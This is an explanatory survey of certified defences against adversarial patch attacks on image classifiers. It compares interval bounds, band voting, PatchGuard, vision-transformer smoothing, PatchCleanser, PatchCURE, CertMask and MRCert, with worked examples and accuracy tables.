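Chiang and colleagues broke two heuristic defences, digital watermarking and local gradient smoothing, on ImageNet, and both also failed on small images. With 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, attacks that took the defence into account cut accuracy from 59.3% to 15.6% for digital watermarking and from 22.1% to 0.5% for local gradient smoothing.

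The 59.3% accuracy under attack should have raised suspicion, because the same defence classified only 45.3% of clean images correctly. When a model is more accurate under attack than without one, the attack was probably weak. Digital watermarking always removes part of the image, which is often the patch in a patched image but part of the object in a clean one.

Chiang and colleagues then built the first certified defence against patches, using interval bounds. The methods that soon overtook it instead make many local predictions, only a few of which a patch can affect, and combine them so that those few cannot change the label.

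### Interval bounds for each location

For any one patch location, the allowed images form a box, so interval bound propagation can compute a lower bound on the margin between the correct class and each rival, as it does for an L∞ budget. Since the attacker chooses the location, the defender repeats the calculation for every location and keeps the lowest bound.

If the margin over the only rival class is x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄, the earlier four-pixel image (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90) has a margin of 1.3. A patch two pixels wide can lower it to 0.6 on the first two pixels, 0.1 on the middle two, and −0.3 on the last two. The image can't be certified because a patch at the last location can make the margin negative, even though the other two locations are safe.

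A 5 by 5 patch can occupy 28 × 28 = 784 locations in a CIFAR-10 image, so a certificate takes 784 interval passes. That is practical when testing a network but very slow when training one, so Chiang and colleagues also trained on samples of locations. One version picked locations at random. Another used a second network to predict the margin at every location, then drew one location per class, favouring those with low predicted margins. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with 5 by 5 patches.

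| Network | Locations used per image in training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | all | 33.5% | 22.0% | 45.8 |
| Small | 1 random | 43.6% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| Small | 10 random | 38.8% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| Small | 10 guided | 37.9% | 18.8% | 3.7 |
| Large | sampled | 47.8% | 30.3% | 15.4 |

For the same network, training on all patch locations worked best. But sampling locations made it practical to train a larger network, which helped more. Training that network on every location would have taken almost 15 days. Guided sampling barely improved on random sampling here and took more than four times as long.

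Chiang and colleagues wrote that the method was "unlikely to scale to ImageNet". Each of the 37,249 possible locations of a 32 by 32 patch would need its own pass. The interval for a value inside the patch has a radius of 0.5, about 16 times the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Even the large network misclassified more than half of the clean images.

### Counting the votes of narrow bands

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a base classifier that receives only one vertical band of the image, s pixels wide, with a special "no data" value everywhere else. It classifies the band at every horizontal position, wrapping round at the edge, so an image w pixels wide gets w votes, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. The method does not require analysing the network.

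A patch can change a band's vote only if it overlaps that band. A patch covering columns i to i + m − 1 overlaps the m + s − 1 bands that start between columns i − s + 1 and i + m − 1. At worst, each of these bands switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, and each switch shrinks the lead by two. A lead of more than 2(m + s − 1) votes is therefore safe, whatever the patch contains.

On a 32-pixel-wide image with m = 5 and s = 4, a patch meets at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands, so the winner needs a lead of 16:

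| Votes for dog and cat | Lead | Worst case after the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 and 5 | 17 | 14 and 13 | certified |
| 21 and 5 | 16 | 13 and 13 | certified if dog wins ties |
| 20 and 6 | 14 | 12 and 14 | no certificate |

Levine and Feizi broke ties in favour of the class with the lower index, so a lead of 16 is enough when the leading class has the lower index, and a lead of 17 is necessary otherwise.

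The method adapts randomised smoothing by hiding pixels instead of adding Gaussian noise. An earlier version for L0 attacks gave the base classifier a random selection of single pixels, which works badly against patches. With 25 random pixels from a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that at least one lies in a given 5 by 5 patch is about 46%. A band four pixels wide contains 128 pixels but overlaps the patch in only 8 of its 32 possible positions, or 25%. The earlier version certified at most 13.3% of CIFAR-10 images against 5 by 5 patches, and none when the classifier received 50 pixels or more.

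There are only 32 bands, so the defender can classify them all instead of sampling. The certificate is then exact, not just highly probable, which explains the "(De)" in the title. Exact counting raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.4% to 57.4% in a direct comparison. It also lets the base classifier abstain or vote for several classes, depending on which scores pass a threshold. The threshold helps on MNIST, where many bands are completely black. Certified accuracy there was 53.2% with the threshold and 22.2% when the classifier had to choose one class for every band.

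The width of the band controls a trade-off, as these results for 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10 validation images show:

| Band width | Bands a patch can meet | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 12 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 15 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

Wider bands make individual votes more accurate but let the patch affect more of them. At a width of 11, the winning class needs a lead of 30 out of 32 votes. The best width hardly depended on the patch size, so one trained network can work for many patch sizes.

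Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks instead of bands. Blocks of 12 by 12 pixels, which overlap a 5 by 5 patch as often as the bands do, certified almost as many CIFAR-10 images but needed 1,024 votes per image instead of 32.

On the CIFAR-10 test images, band voting reached 57.6% certified and 83.8% clean accuracy, compared with 30.3% and 47.8% for interval bounds. Interval bounds did better on MNIST, with 60.4% certified accuracy to band voting's 52.4%. On ImageNet, band voting certified 13.9% of images against 42 by 42 patches, with 44.6% clean accuracy. This was the first certificate to work at that scale, but it took about 2.5 GPU-seconds per image.

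### Small receptive fields and secure aggregation

A convolutional network can produce many local predictions in a single pass. Its last layer holds a grid of features, each computed from a region of the image called its receptive field. In an ordinary ResNet-50 this region is 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the image, so a patch anywhere can affect most features.

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) tested a patch covering 3% of the pixels on 5,000 ImageNet images. The patch raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the final label was wrong 99.9% of the time. The corrupted features also had unusually large values. Ordinary networks average their features, so a few huge values can decide the result.

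BagNet, an existing design, shrinks the receptive field by replacing many 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters. BagNet-17, which has receptive fields of 17 by 17 pixels, produces a grid of 26 by 26 features spaced 8 pixels apart. A 32-pixel patch can affect (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 features in each direction, or 36 of the 676 features. The defence must then combine the features so that those 36 cannot dominate.

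Clipped BagNet, published by Zhanyuan Zhang and co-authors in 2020, limits the size of each contribution. It replaces every local logit u with tanh(0.05u − 1), which always lies between −1 and 1. A corrupted feature can then add at most 2 to a wrong class's advantage over the correct one. If the patch can reach k features and the correct class leads by more than 2k on the remaining features, the patch cannot change the label. Like the similar rule for bands, this one assumes the worst case for every vote the patch can reach.

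PatchGuard instead removes suspicious features. For each class, it sets negative evidence to zero, finds the window of features with the most evidence for that class, and deletes it. The window is as large as the area that a patch could corrupt. PatchGuard then predicts the class with the most remaining evidence.

Suppose an image has five features and a patch can corrupt any one of them. The evidence for the correct class is 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the evidence for a wrong class is 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1. An attacker who controls the first feature sets it to 0 for the correct class and 100 for the wrong one. The totals become 12 and 105, so an ordinary network would misclassify the image. PatchGuard deletes the largest entry for each class, which leaves 8 for the correct class and 5 for the wrong one.

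Forging a smaller value does not help the attacker. If the forged value is 1.9 instead of 100, PatchGuard deletes the 2 and leaves 4.9. The deleted value is always at least as large as the forged one, so the wrong class never keeps more evidence than it had outside the corrupted feature. In the worst case, the correct class loses the corrupted feature and then the largest of the others. The certificate compares these two limits at every patch location. In this example, the correct class keeps at least 8 everywhere and the wrong class at most 5, so no patch can succeed.

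On ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the pixels, this rule certified 26.0% of images, compared with 7.1% for Clipped BagNet. Part of the gain comes from training PatchGuard's network with the certificate in mind. PatchGuard took 16.6 milliseconds per image on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, while the same masking rule applied to bands took 404.4 milliseconds. However, PatchGuard's window size must be fixed in advance, so a model has no certificates for patches that exceed its assumed limit, whereas band voting can be checked against any patch size afterwards.

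### Using the position of the votes

Doubling the number of reachable votes is more cautious than necessary because it assumes that every vote within the patch's reach originally went to the winner, even though the defender can see how those bands voted. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, counted the votes for each patch location instead. The label is safe if, for every location, the winner's lead among the votes out of reach is larger than the number within reach.

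In the earlier example, a patch can reach 8 of the 32 bands. Suppose 20 bands vote for dog and 8 for cat, spread evenly enough that any 8 neighbouring bands contain 5 votes for dog and 2 for cat. The lead is 12, too small for the doubled rule. But the other 24 bands contain 15 votes for dog and 6 for cat, so even if all 8 reachable bands switch to cat, dog wins by 15 to 14. On the same trained model, this check typically certified about 3 percentage points more images.

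Their defence, BagCert, applies the rule to a network with small receptive fields. Each region votes 0 or 1 for every class, and training directly increases the margin that the certificate needs. The jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so backpropagation replaces it with a smooth curve, much as an attacker does with BPDA. On CIFAR-10, BagCert reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against 5 by 5 patches.

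Whether a single pass saves time depends on the image size and the method it replaces. According to 2021 slides from Bosch, where Metzen and Yatsura worked, BagCert takes 39 to 49 seconds to certify 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 788 seconds for block voting and 28 for band voting. Band voting was faster because it used a smaller network and needs only 32 passes on such small images, though it needs hundreds on ImageNet.

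### Band voting with vision transformers

A vision transformer suits band voting better than a convolutional network does. It turns each square of the image, usually 16 by 16 pixels, into a list of numbers called a token, and its attention layers let every token use information from every other token. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, pointed out that the network can therefore combine information from the whole length of a band in its first layer, and that it can also drop the tokens that contain no visible pixels. A band 19 pixels wide usually touches only 28 of the 196 tokens in a 224 by 224 image.

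They kept the voting procedure fixed and changed only the base classifier to isolate the effect of the architecture. They also stopped the ResNet's training early, which made it a much stronger baseline than the original. The table gives ImageNet results for patches covering 2% of the pixels, with the time for 1,024 images.

| Base classifier | Bands | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds |
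|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 wide | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 19 wide | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| ViT-B | 19 wide | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 37 wide | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| ViT-B | 19 wide, every tenth | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |

ViT-S has slightly fewer parameters than ResNet-50, so its 13-point gain in certified accuracy does not come from size. Using only every tenth band made the larger ViT-B almost ten times faster and lowered its certified accuracy by 1.4 points. It then took 3.2 seconds, about five times as long as an ordinary, undefended ResNet-50.

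*Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) improved the training. Its network, ECViT, learns to reconstruct a larger part of the image from a smaller one while it learns to classify. It first recovers the whole image from 60% of it, then 60% from 30%, and finally 30% from a single band. The targets are the features that a pretrained model computes from the full image. ECViT also restricts attention to one band at a time, so it can process several bands in one pass and needs 37 passes instead of 224. With bands 37 pixels wide, it reached 78.6% clean and 41.7% certified accuracy.

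Later work has kept this approach. *MRCert* (2026), a study of certificates for images that may already contain a patch, treats CrossCert, a 2024 method, as the leading voting-based defence and notes that CrossCert recovers labels in the same general way as the smoothed transformers.

### What a single vote can see

The table below gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, using results from the year shown. The CIFAR-10 patches are 5 by 5 pixels, and the ImageNet patches cover 2% of the image.

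| Defence | Year | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Chiang and colleagues) | 2020 | 47.8% / 30.3% | not feasible |
| Clipped BagNet | 2020 | 84.2% / 9.3% | 49.5% / 7.1% |
| Band voting, ResNet (Levine and Feizi) | 2020 | 83.8% / 57.6% | 44.6% / 13.9% |
| PatchGuard (Xiang and colleagues) | 2020 | 84.6% / 57.7% | 54.6% / 26.0% |
| BagCert (Metzen and Yatsura) | 2021 | 86% / 60% | 46.0% / 23.0% |
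| Band voting, ViT-B (Salman and colleagues) | 2021 | not comparable | 73.2% / 38.2% |
| ECViT-B (Chen and colleagues) | 2022 | not comparable | 78.6% / 41.7% |

PatchGuard's CIFAR-10 result uses bands and its ImageNet result uses BagNet-17. Both transformer papers report CIFAR-10 results for 4 by 4 patches. However, the older figures they list for comparison match PatchGuard's figures for patches covering 2.4% of the pixels (5 by 5), so either the patch-size label or the comparison is wrong.

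In all the voting and small-field defences, each local prediction uses too little of the image. A 17 by 17 field covers 0.6% of a 224 by 224 picture. That can be enough to distinguish ten very different classes, as in ImageNette, where PatchGuard kept 95.0% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, an undefended BagNet reached only 56.5%, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. PatchGuard's masking lowered accuracy by about 2 more points, so nearly all of its loss in clean accuracy came from the small fields. Small fields also limit certified accuracy, which can never exceed clean accuracy.

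Enlarging the receptive fields doesn't solve the problem. On ImageNette with 2% patches, widening them from 17 by 17 to 33 by 33 pixels raised PatchGuard's clean accuracy from 95.0% to 96.3% but lowered its certified accuracy from 86.7% to 86.0%.

Transformers recovered most of the clean accuracy but much less of the certified accuracy. A 32-pixel patch can meet 68 of the 224 bands that are 37 pixels wide. A correct label requires only that the right class get more votes than any other, but a certificate requires a lead of about 136, twice the number of bands the patch can meet. That takes 180 of the 224 votes if all the others go to one rival. Each vote comes from a band that shows a sixth of the picture and may miss the object altogether. If the bands are wider than 81 pixels, the patch can meet more than half of them, and no certificate is possible even if every band votes correctly.

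In the later *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues hide a small part of the image and classify the rest. This method reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against patches of the same size.

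## Certified patch defences that mask the image

PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, works with any image classifier. It puts a blank mask over a small part of the image, and if the mask hides the whole patch, the attacker has no influence on that prediction. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser tries many masks and uses a second round of masking to decide which prediction to trust.

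### A set of masks that covers every patch

The masks must form a covering set, which means that wherever the attacker puts the patch, at least one mask hides all of it. One mask for each of the 37,249 possible locations of a 32 by 32 patch would do this, but a few larger masks would also work.

Suppose the image is n pixels wide, the patch is p pixels wide, and the defender wants k masks along each side. PatchCleanser starts a new mask every s pixels and makes each mask m pixels wide:

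s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉, m = p + s − 1

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six mask positions along each side, s = ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back so that it ends at the edge of the image. The mask that starts at column 33 hides every patch that starts between columns 33 and 65. A patch that starts at column 66 would stick out by one pixel, but the next mask starts at that column and hides it.

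Using the same six positions vertically gives 36 square masks, each hiding 8.2% of the image. Fewer masks mean fewer predictions, but each mask must be larger. With two positions per side, the four masks are 128 pixels wide and each hides about a third of the image.

### Two rounds of predictions

In the first round, the defence classifies the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the predictions agree, it returns the label they share. They usually agree on a clean image, because one small mask seldom hides enough of the object to change the label.

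If the predictions disagree, the defence checks each mask that gave a label other than the most common one. It keeps that mask in place, adds every other mask in turn, and classifies the results. If all these two-mask predictions match the label from the first mask alone, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it discards the mask and checks the next. If it discards every such mask, it returns the most common label.

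For example, take a photograph of a dog and four masks, A to D, where only B hides the patch. The attacker makes the classifier return "cat" under A and C and "fox" under D. B removes the patch, so the classifier returns "dog". The majority label is "cat", and the second round examines B and D:

| Dissenting mask | Alone | Adding A | Adding B | Adding C | Adding D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
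| B | dog | dog | – | dog | dog | return "dog" |
| D | fox | fox | dog | fox | – | discard |

The attacker can influence D's predictions when the second mask is A or C, but adding B removes the patch and exposes the disagreement.

### Why no patch can change the output

On the clean image, the certificate requires only that the classifier return the correct label y under every pair of masks. A pair may use the same mask twice, so the classifier must also be correct under each mask alone.

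Now let an attacker add any patch of the assumed size. At least one mask, m*, hides it completely. With m* in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, because the two differed only inside the patch. There are four cases:

1. **All first-round predictions agree.** One of them comes from m*, which gives y, so the shared label is y.
2. **A dissenting mask gives a wrong label.** Its second round includes m*. That pair removes the patch and gives y, which contradicts the dissenting label, so the defence discards the mask.
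3. **The majority label is wrong.** Then m* is a dissenting mask with the label y. Adding any second mask gives a clean image under two masks, which the classifier labels y. All of m*'s second-round predictions therefore agree, and the defence returns y.
4. **The majority label is y.** Every dissenting label is then wrong. By case 2 the defence discards them all, and it returns the majority label.

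The output is y in every case. The proof makes no assumption about the patch's content or the classifier's internal workings, so it also covers an attacker who knows both the model and the defence.

To check the condition with 36 masks, the defender needs 36 predictions with a single mask and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 with two different masks, or 666 in total. These predictions on the clean image cover all 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible patch contents at all 37,249 locations. If any prediction is wrong, the image cannot be certified, although the defence may still return the correct label under every attack.

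Classifying a new image takes 666 predictions in the worst case, but usually far fewer, and only 36 when the first round is unanimous. Xiang and colleagues describe a faster second round, which applies two masks that give different labels together and discards any mask whose label differs from the resulting prediction. The mask m* is never discarded, because every pair that includes it gives y. Each comparison removes at least one mask, so 36 + 35 = 71 predictions are always enough. The certificate is the same, but clean accuracy is slightly lower, because this version more easily accepts a wrong minority label on uncertified images.

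### Accuracy and speed on ImageNet

The table gives PatchCleanser's results with a vision transformer and 36 masks. The same transformer without a defence has 84.8% clean accuracy.

| Patch | Share of the image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 × 22 | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 32 × 32 | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 39 × 39 | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 64 × 64 | 8% | above 80% | 46.1% |
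| 112 × 112 | 25% | above 80% | 20.5% |

Against patches covering 2% of the pixels, the defence lowers clean accuracy by less than one point, and its certified accuracy is about 20 points higher than that of the best band-voting transformer in the previous section. On CIFAR-10, with patches covering 2.4% of the pixels, it reached 98.7% clean and 89.1% certified accuracy, compared with BagCert's 60% certified accuracy.

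The table also shows that preparing for larger patches reduces the share of images a defender can certify. The certificate depends only on the masks, so a defender who prepares for 64-pixel patches certifies 46.1% of images even if every real patch is 32 pixels wide.

Certified accuracy varies greatly between classes. It is 100% for hamsters and African hunting dogs but 4% for screens. Larger objects are generally easier to certify, since two masks can hide a small object completely.

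Xiang and colleagues also used an adapted version of Auto-PGD to make patches against the undefended transformer on 1,000 ImageNet images, then tested PatchCleanser on the patched images. PatchCleanser's accuracy was 77.2% when the attack used 100 steps and one random patch location, and 69.9% when it used 200 steps and ten locations. Its certified accuracy on these images was 63.6%.

The main drawback is speed. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image, about 40 times the undefended transformer's 16.7 milliseconds. With four masks it took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. Several graphics cards can run the masked predictions in parallel, which shortens the wait without reducing the total computation.

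### PatchCURE: running most of the network once

PatchCleanser runs the whole network once for every mask. In *PatchCURE*, Xiang and colleagues split the network in two. The front part processes the unmasked image once, and the defence then masks the resulting features instead of the pixels, so only the back part runs again for each mask.

In an ordinary vision transformer, attention can spread the patch's influence to every feature in the first layer, so masking a few features would not remove it. PatchCURE therefore restricts attention in the front part of the network to small groups of tokens. In one version, each group covers a vertical band 32 pixels wide. A 224-pixel image has seven bands, and a 32-pixel patch can touch at most two neighbouring ones. Masking those bands removes every feature the patch could have changed, so PatchCleanser's proof applies to the features as it did to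 the pixels.

The network has 12 attention layers, and the defender chooses how many to put in the front part. The table gives ImageNet results for 2% patches. PatchCleanser's figures are slightly lower than before because this comparison used no extra training data.

| Defence | Layers in front part | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
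| PatchCURE, 32-pixel bands | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, 32-pixel bands | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, 32-pixel bands | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, 32-pixel bands | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| PatchCURE, 16-pixel bands | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| PatchCURE, 32-pixel squares | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser | – | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchGuard | – | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |

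When all 12 layers are in the front part, the back part only averages the features and applies one linear layer, so repeating it takes almost no compute. This version runs about as fast as the undefended network, and the share of images it certifies is 18 percentage points higher than for PatchGuard, the best earlier defence of similar speed.

Moving all 12 layers to the back part raises clean accuracy by 3.9 points and certified accuracy by 3.6. The shape of the groups has a much larger effect on certified accuracy. With 32-pixel bands, two masks can hide four of the seven bands, which is more than half the image. With 32-pixel squares, the patch touches at most four of the 49 squares, so the masks can be much smaller. But the defence needs many more of them, which makes it about ten times slower.

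### Detecting a patch needs only one mask

Minority Reports, a 2020 defence by Michael McCoyd and co-authors, gives a weaker guarantee with a simpler condition. It raises an alarm when masked predictions disagree but doesn't try to recover the correct label. The guarantee holds if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under each mask applied on its own. Some mask hides the patch and gives the correct label, so any attack that causes a wrong label under another mask also causes a disagreement.

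Detection certifies more images because its condition is easier to meet. In the PatchCURE comparison, Minority Reports reached 74.3% on ImageNet against 2% patches, and ViP, a transformer-based defence, reached 74.6%. However, an attacker can trigger the alarm at will, which matters for a driverless car with no person to take over. Clean accuracy is also only 74.3% and 74.6%, because clean images set off false alarms when the predictions on them disagree.

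### CertMask's single round

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, proposed recovering the label in one round of masking. Its masks overlap so that at least k of them hide the patch completely, wherever it is. If the predictions on the masked images all agree, the defence returns the shared label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, it returns that label, on the assumption that these votes come from the k masks that hide the patch. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

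With k = 6 and a vision transformer, CertMask reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against 2% patches, the latter 13.4 points above PatchCleanser. The abstract gives this as the largest gain, but the paper's results include larger ones, such as 15.0 points for the same network against 3% patches. On CIFAR-10, CertMask reports 96.4% certified accuracy, compared with 89.1% for PatchCleanser.

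CertMask's number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of the number of masks. But CertMask uses many more masks. For a 32-pixel patch, its masks are 48 pixels wide, and its formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than the 666 predictions PatchCleanser needs at most.

A more serious problem is that CertMask's proofs do not show that the voting rule returns the right label. Its four theorems concern only geometry: when a mask hides a patch, how many masks are necessary, and how close one of the layouts comes to that minimum. A simple example shows how the voting rule can return the wrong label.

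Suppose there are eight masks and k = 2, and the classifier labels a clean picture of a dog correctly under every mask. When an attacker adds a patch, the two masks that hide it still give "dog". A proof has to assume the attacker controls the other six predictions. If five of them are "cat" and one is "dog", the totals are five for "cat" and three for "dog". No label appears exactly twice, so the defence returns the majority label, "cat". If the six are two votes for "cat" and four for "fox", both "dog" and "cat" appear exactly twice, and the rule does not determine which to return.

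PatchCleanser assumes that the clean image keeps its label under every pair of masks, and proves from this that the output is correct. CertMask also has to assume that the attacker won't arrange the remaining votes to make the output wrong, but its threat model doesn't rule this out.

CertMask's figures look more like the results of a single-mask check, which would be enough for detection. Its 75.5% is close to the 74.3% and 74.6% of the detection defences. The two mask layouts that Lyu and colleagues compare also fit this reading. One repeats a single grid of masks six times. For 3% patches, it gives 82.0% clean and 78.6% certified accuracy, exactly the same as using the grid once, because repeating identical masks adds no information. The other shifts the grids, and its certified accuracy falls from 78.6% to 74.0% as k rises from 1 to 6, as one would expect if every additional mask position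 were another test to pass.

The 13.4-point gain therefore shouldn't count as an improvement over PatchCleanser until someone proves that the voting rule works or replaces it.

### Training a classifier to tolerate masks

A classifier that makes mistakes when part of the image is missing will fail the 666 checks, even if it is accurate on complete images. Xiang and colleagues therefore trained PatchCleanser's classifiers with Cutout, which blanked out two 128-pixel squares at random positions in each training image. The table shows certified accuracy with and without this training, for patches covering 2% of the pixels on ImageNet and 2.4% on the other two datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

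| Data | Network | Without Cutout | With Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet | 41.6% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 39.4% | 78.8% |
| SVHN | ResNet | 0.9% | 65.3% |

The SVHN network had about 97% clean accuracy with or without Cutout, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference. SVHN images centre on a single digit, which a mask can easily hide.

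Classifiers often tolerate random squares easily, so Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, trained on the most damaging masks instead, much as adversarial training uses the most damaging perturbations. Trying all 666 combinations for every training image would take too long, so their method, Greedy Cutout, finds the single mask that raises the loss most and then the worst second mask to add. This takes 36 + 35 = 71 predictions per image. A faster version takes 26 predictions by starting with nine large masks and testing smaller ones only where the large ones do the most damage. For a transformer on ImageNet with 3% patches, certified accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.3%.

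### Traffic signs

Traffic signs are an extreme case because the symbol at the centre determines the class. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, from November 2026, tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 images from a German benchmark with 43 classes of sign. A small convolutional network with ordinary training was 97.9% accurate on complete images. A single mask near the border caused about 3% error, but each of the four central masks caused 50% to 59%. Signs for limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same when the digits are hidden, and PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

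The team left the defence unchanged and retrained the classifier with every training image covered by a random pair of the defence's own masks. Half the time, they drew one mask of the pair from the central 16 of the 36 positions. The patches covered 2.4% of the pixels. In the table, "under attack" means accuracy with the defence in place.

| Network | Training | Clean, with defence | Certified | Under attack |
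|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small convolutional | mask-aware | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | mask-aware | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, the defended networks were less accurate under this attack than the undefended ones, which kept 76.1% and 76.6% accuracy. This happened because the attack was fairly weak and the masks themselves caused errors. The attack targeted the undefended classifier, so an adaptive attack could lower the figures in the last column, though not the certified ones.

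The rise from 4.8% to 60.0% shows how much a certificate depends on training, but it exaggerates the advantage of this method. The baseline was trained without masks, whereas PatchCleanser normally uses Cutout, which produced a similar rise on SVHN. The team also trained each network only once. A comparison with Cutout or Greedy Cutout on the same signs would show whether the bias towards the centre helps.

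### Certified accuracy in 2026

The highest certified accuracy on ImageNet for 2% patches that comes with a proof of the correct label is 64.9%, which Lyu and colleagues list for the faster version of Greedy Cutout. The table compares the main options.

| Defence | What the proof guarantees | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout | correct label | 82.4% | 64.9% |
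| PatchCleanser with Cutout | correct label | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | correct label | 78.3% | 44.2% |
| ViP, detection only | correct label or an alarm | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| CertMask | patch coverage only | 84.5% | 75.5% |

All these figures come from clean test images with known labels. A deployed system receives images without labels, some of which may already contain a patch. It could run PatchCleanser's check with the classifier's prediction in place of the correct label, but *MRCert* proves that this check always fails when a patch has changed the prediction on an image that was certifiable before the attack. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which differs from the prediction on the unmasked image. The defence still returns the correct label, but the user gets no certificate for it.

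*MRCert* solves this by requiring agreement under more masks. If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every combination of four masks, the defence can recover and certify the label of every patched version. Only 15.6% of ImageNet images meet this condition for 32-pixel patches, and 38.7% for 16-pixel patches. Clean accuracy is 81.3%, almost the same as PatchCURE's 81.4% in the same comparison, but certified accuracy on clean images falls from 53.4% to 39.5% for 32-pixel patches.

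In a test with real attacks using 16-pixel patches, *MRCert* returned and certified the correct label for 35.1% of the images on which the patch had fooled the undefended classifier. PatchCURE certified none of them. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with *MRCert* took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

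## What patch certificates leave uncovered

PatchCleanser's proof needs a mask that hides everything the attacker changed. The defender must therefore know the patch's shape and maximum size, and the attacker must use a single patch and leave the rest of the image unchanged. If any of these assumptions fails, the defence may still return the correct label, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

### Patches of the wrong size or shape

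The proof fails if the patch is even one pixel wider than the masks were designed for. The earlier 64-pixel masks, for example, were designed for 32-pixel patches. If a 33-pixel patch covers columns 65 to 97, the mask starting at column 33 stops at column 96 and the next mask starts at column 66, so each leaves one column of the patch visible. The masks still hide a 33-pixel square at about 96% of its possible positions, but the attacker can choose one of the others.

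A defender can prepare for larger patches, but this lowers certified accuracy, as described earlier. Masking handles large patches better than voting. Xiang and colleagues found that band voting and Clipped BagNet certified no ImageNet images against 96-pixel patches, while PatchCleanser still certified 20.5% against 112-pixel ones. Xiang and colleagues listed the need to know the patch size as an open problem in 2021, and Lyu and colleagues left it to future work in 2025.

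Whether a mask can cover a patch depends on the patch's shape as well as its area. A strip 4 pixels wide and 128 pixels long has half the area of a 32 by 32 square, but it doesn't fit inside any of the 64-pixel masks. To cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, Xiang and colleagues combined masks for six patch shapes, ranging from 5 by 224 to 224 by 5 pixels. For example, a rectangle between 13 and 23 pixels high can be at most 38 pixels wide, so it fits inside the 23 by 38 shape.

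Interval bounds are more flexible, because a defender can recompute them for another shape after training. Chiang and colleagues found that the robustness of their certified networks carried over to patch shapes not used in training.

### More than one patch

If two patches are far apart, every mask leaves at least one of them visible. An attacker may then be able to make all 36 first-round predictions agree on the same wrong label, which PatchCleanser would return. A defence that only detects attacks would also miss this, because it raises an alarm only when predictions disagree.

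To handle two patches, the defence can use two masks wherever the original method used one. Some pair of masks then hides both patches, but the certificate requires correct predictions under every combination of four masks. With 36 masks there are 66,711 such combinations, about 100 times the original 666. Four masks also hide much more of the object than two.

Xiang and colleagues measured the loss in certified accuracy on 500 images from each dataset:

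| Patches the attacker may use | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 96.6% | 68.2% | 92.6% |
| Any rectangle up to 1% | 91.8% | 49.8% | 82.6% |
| One square, 2% | 95.6% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
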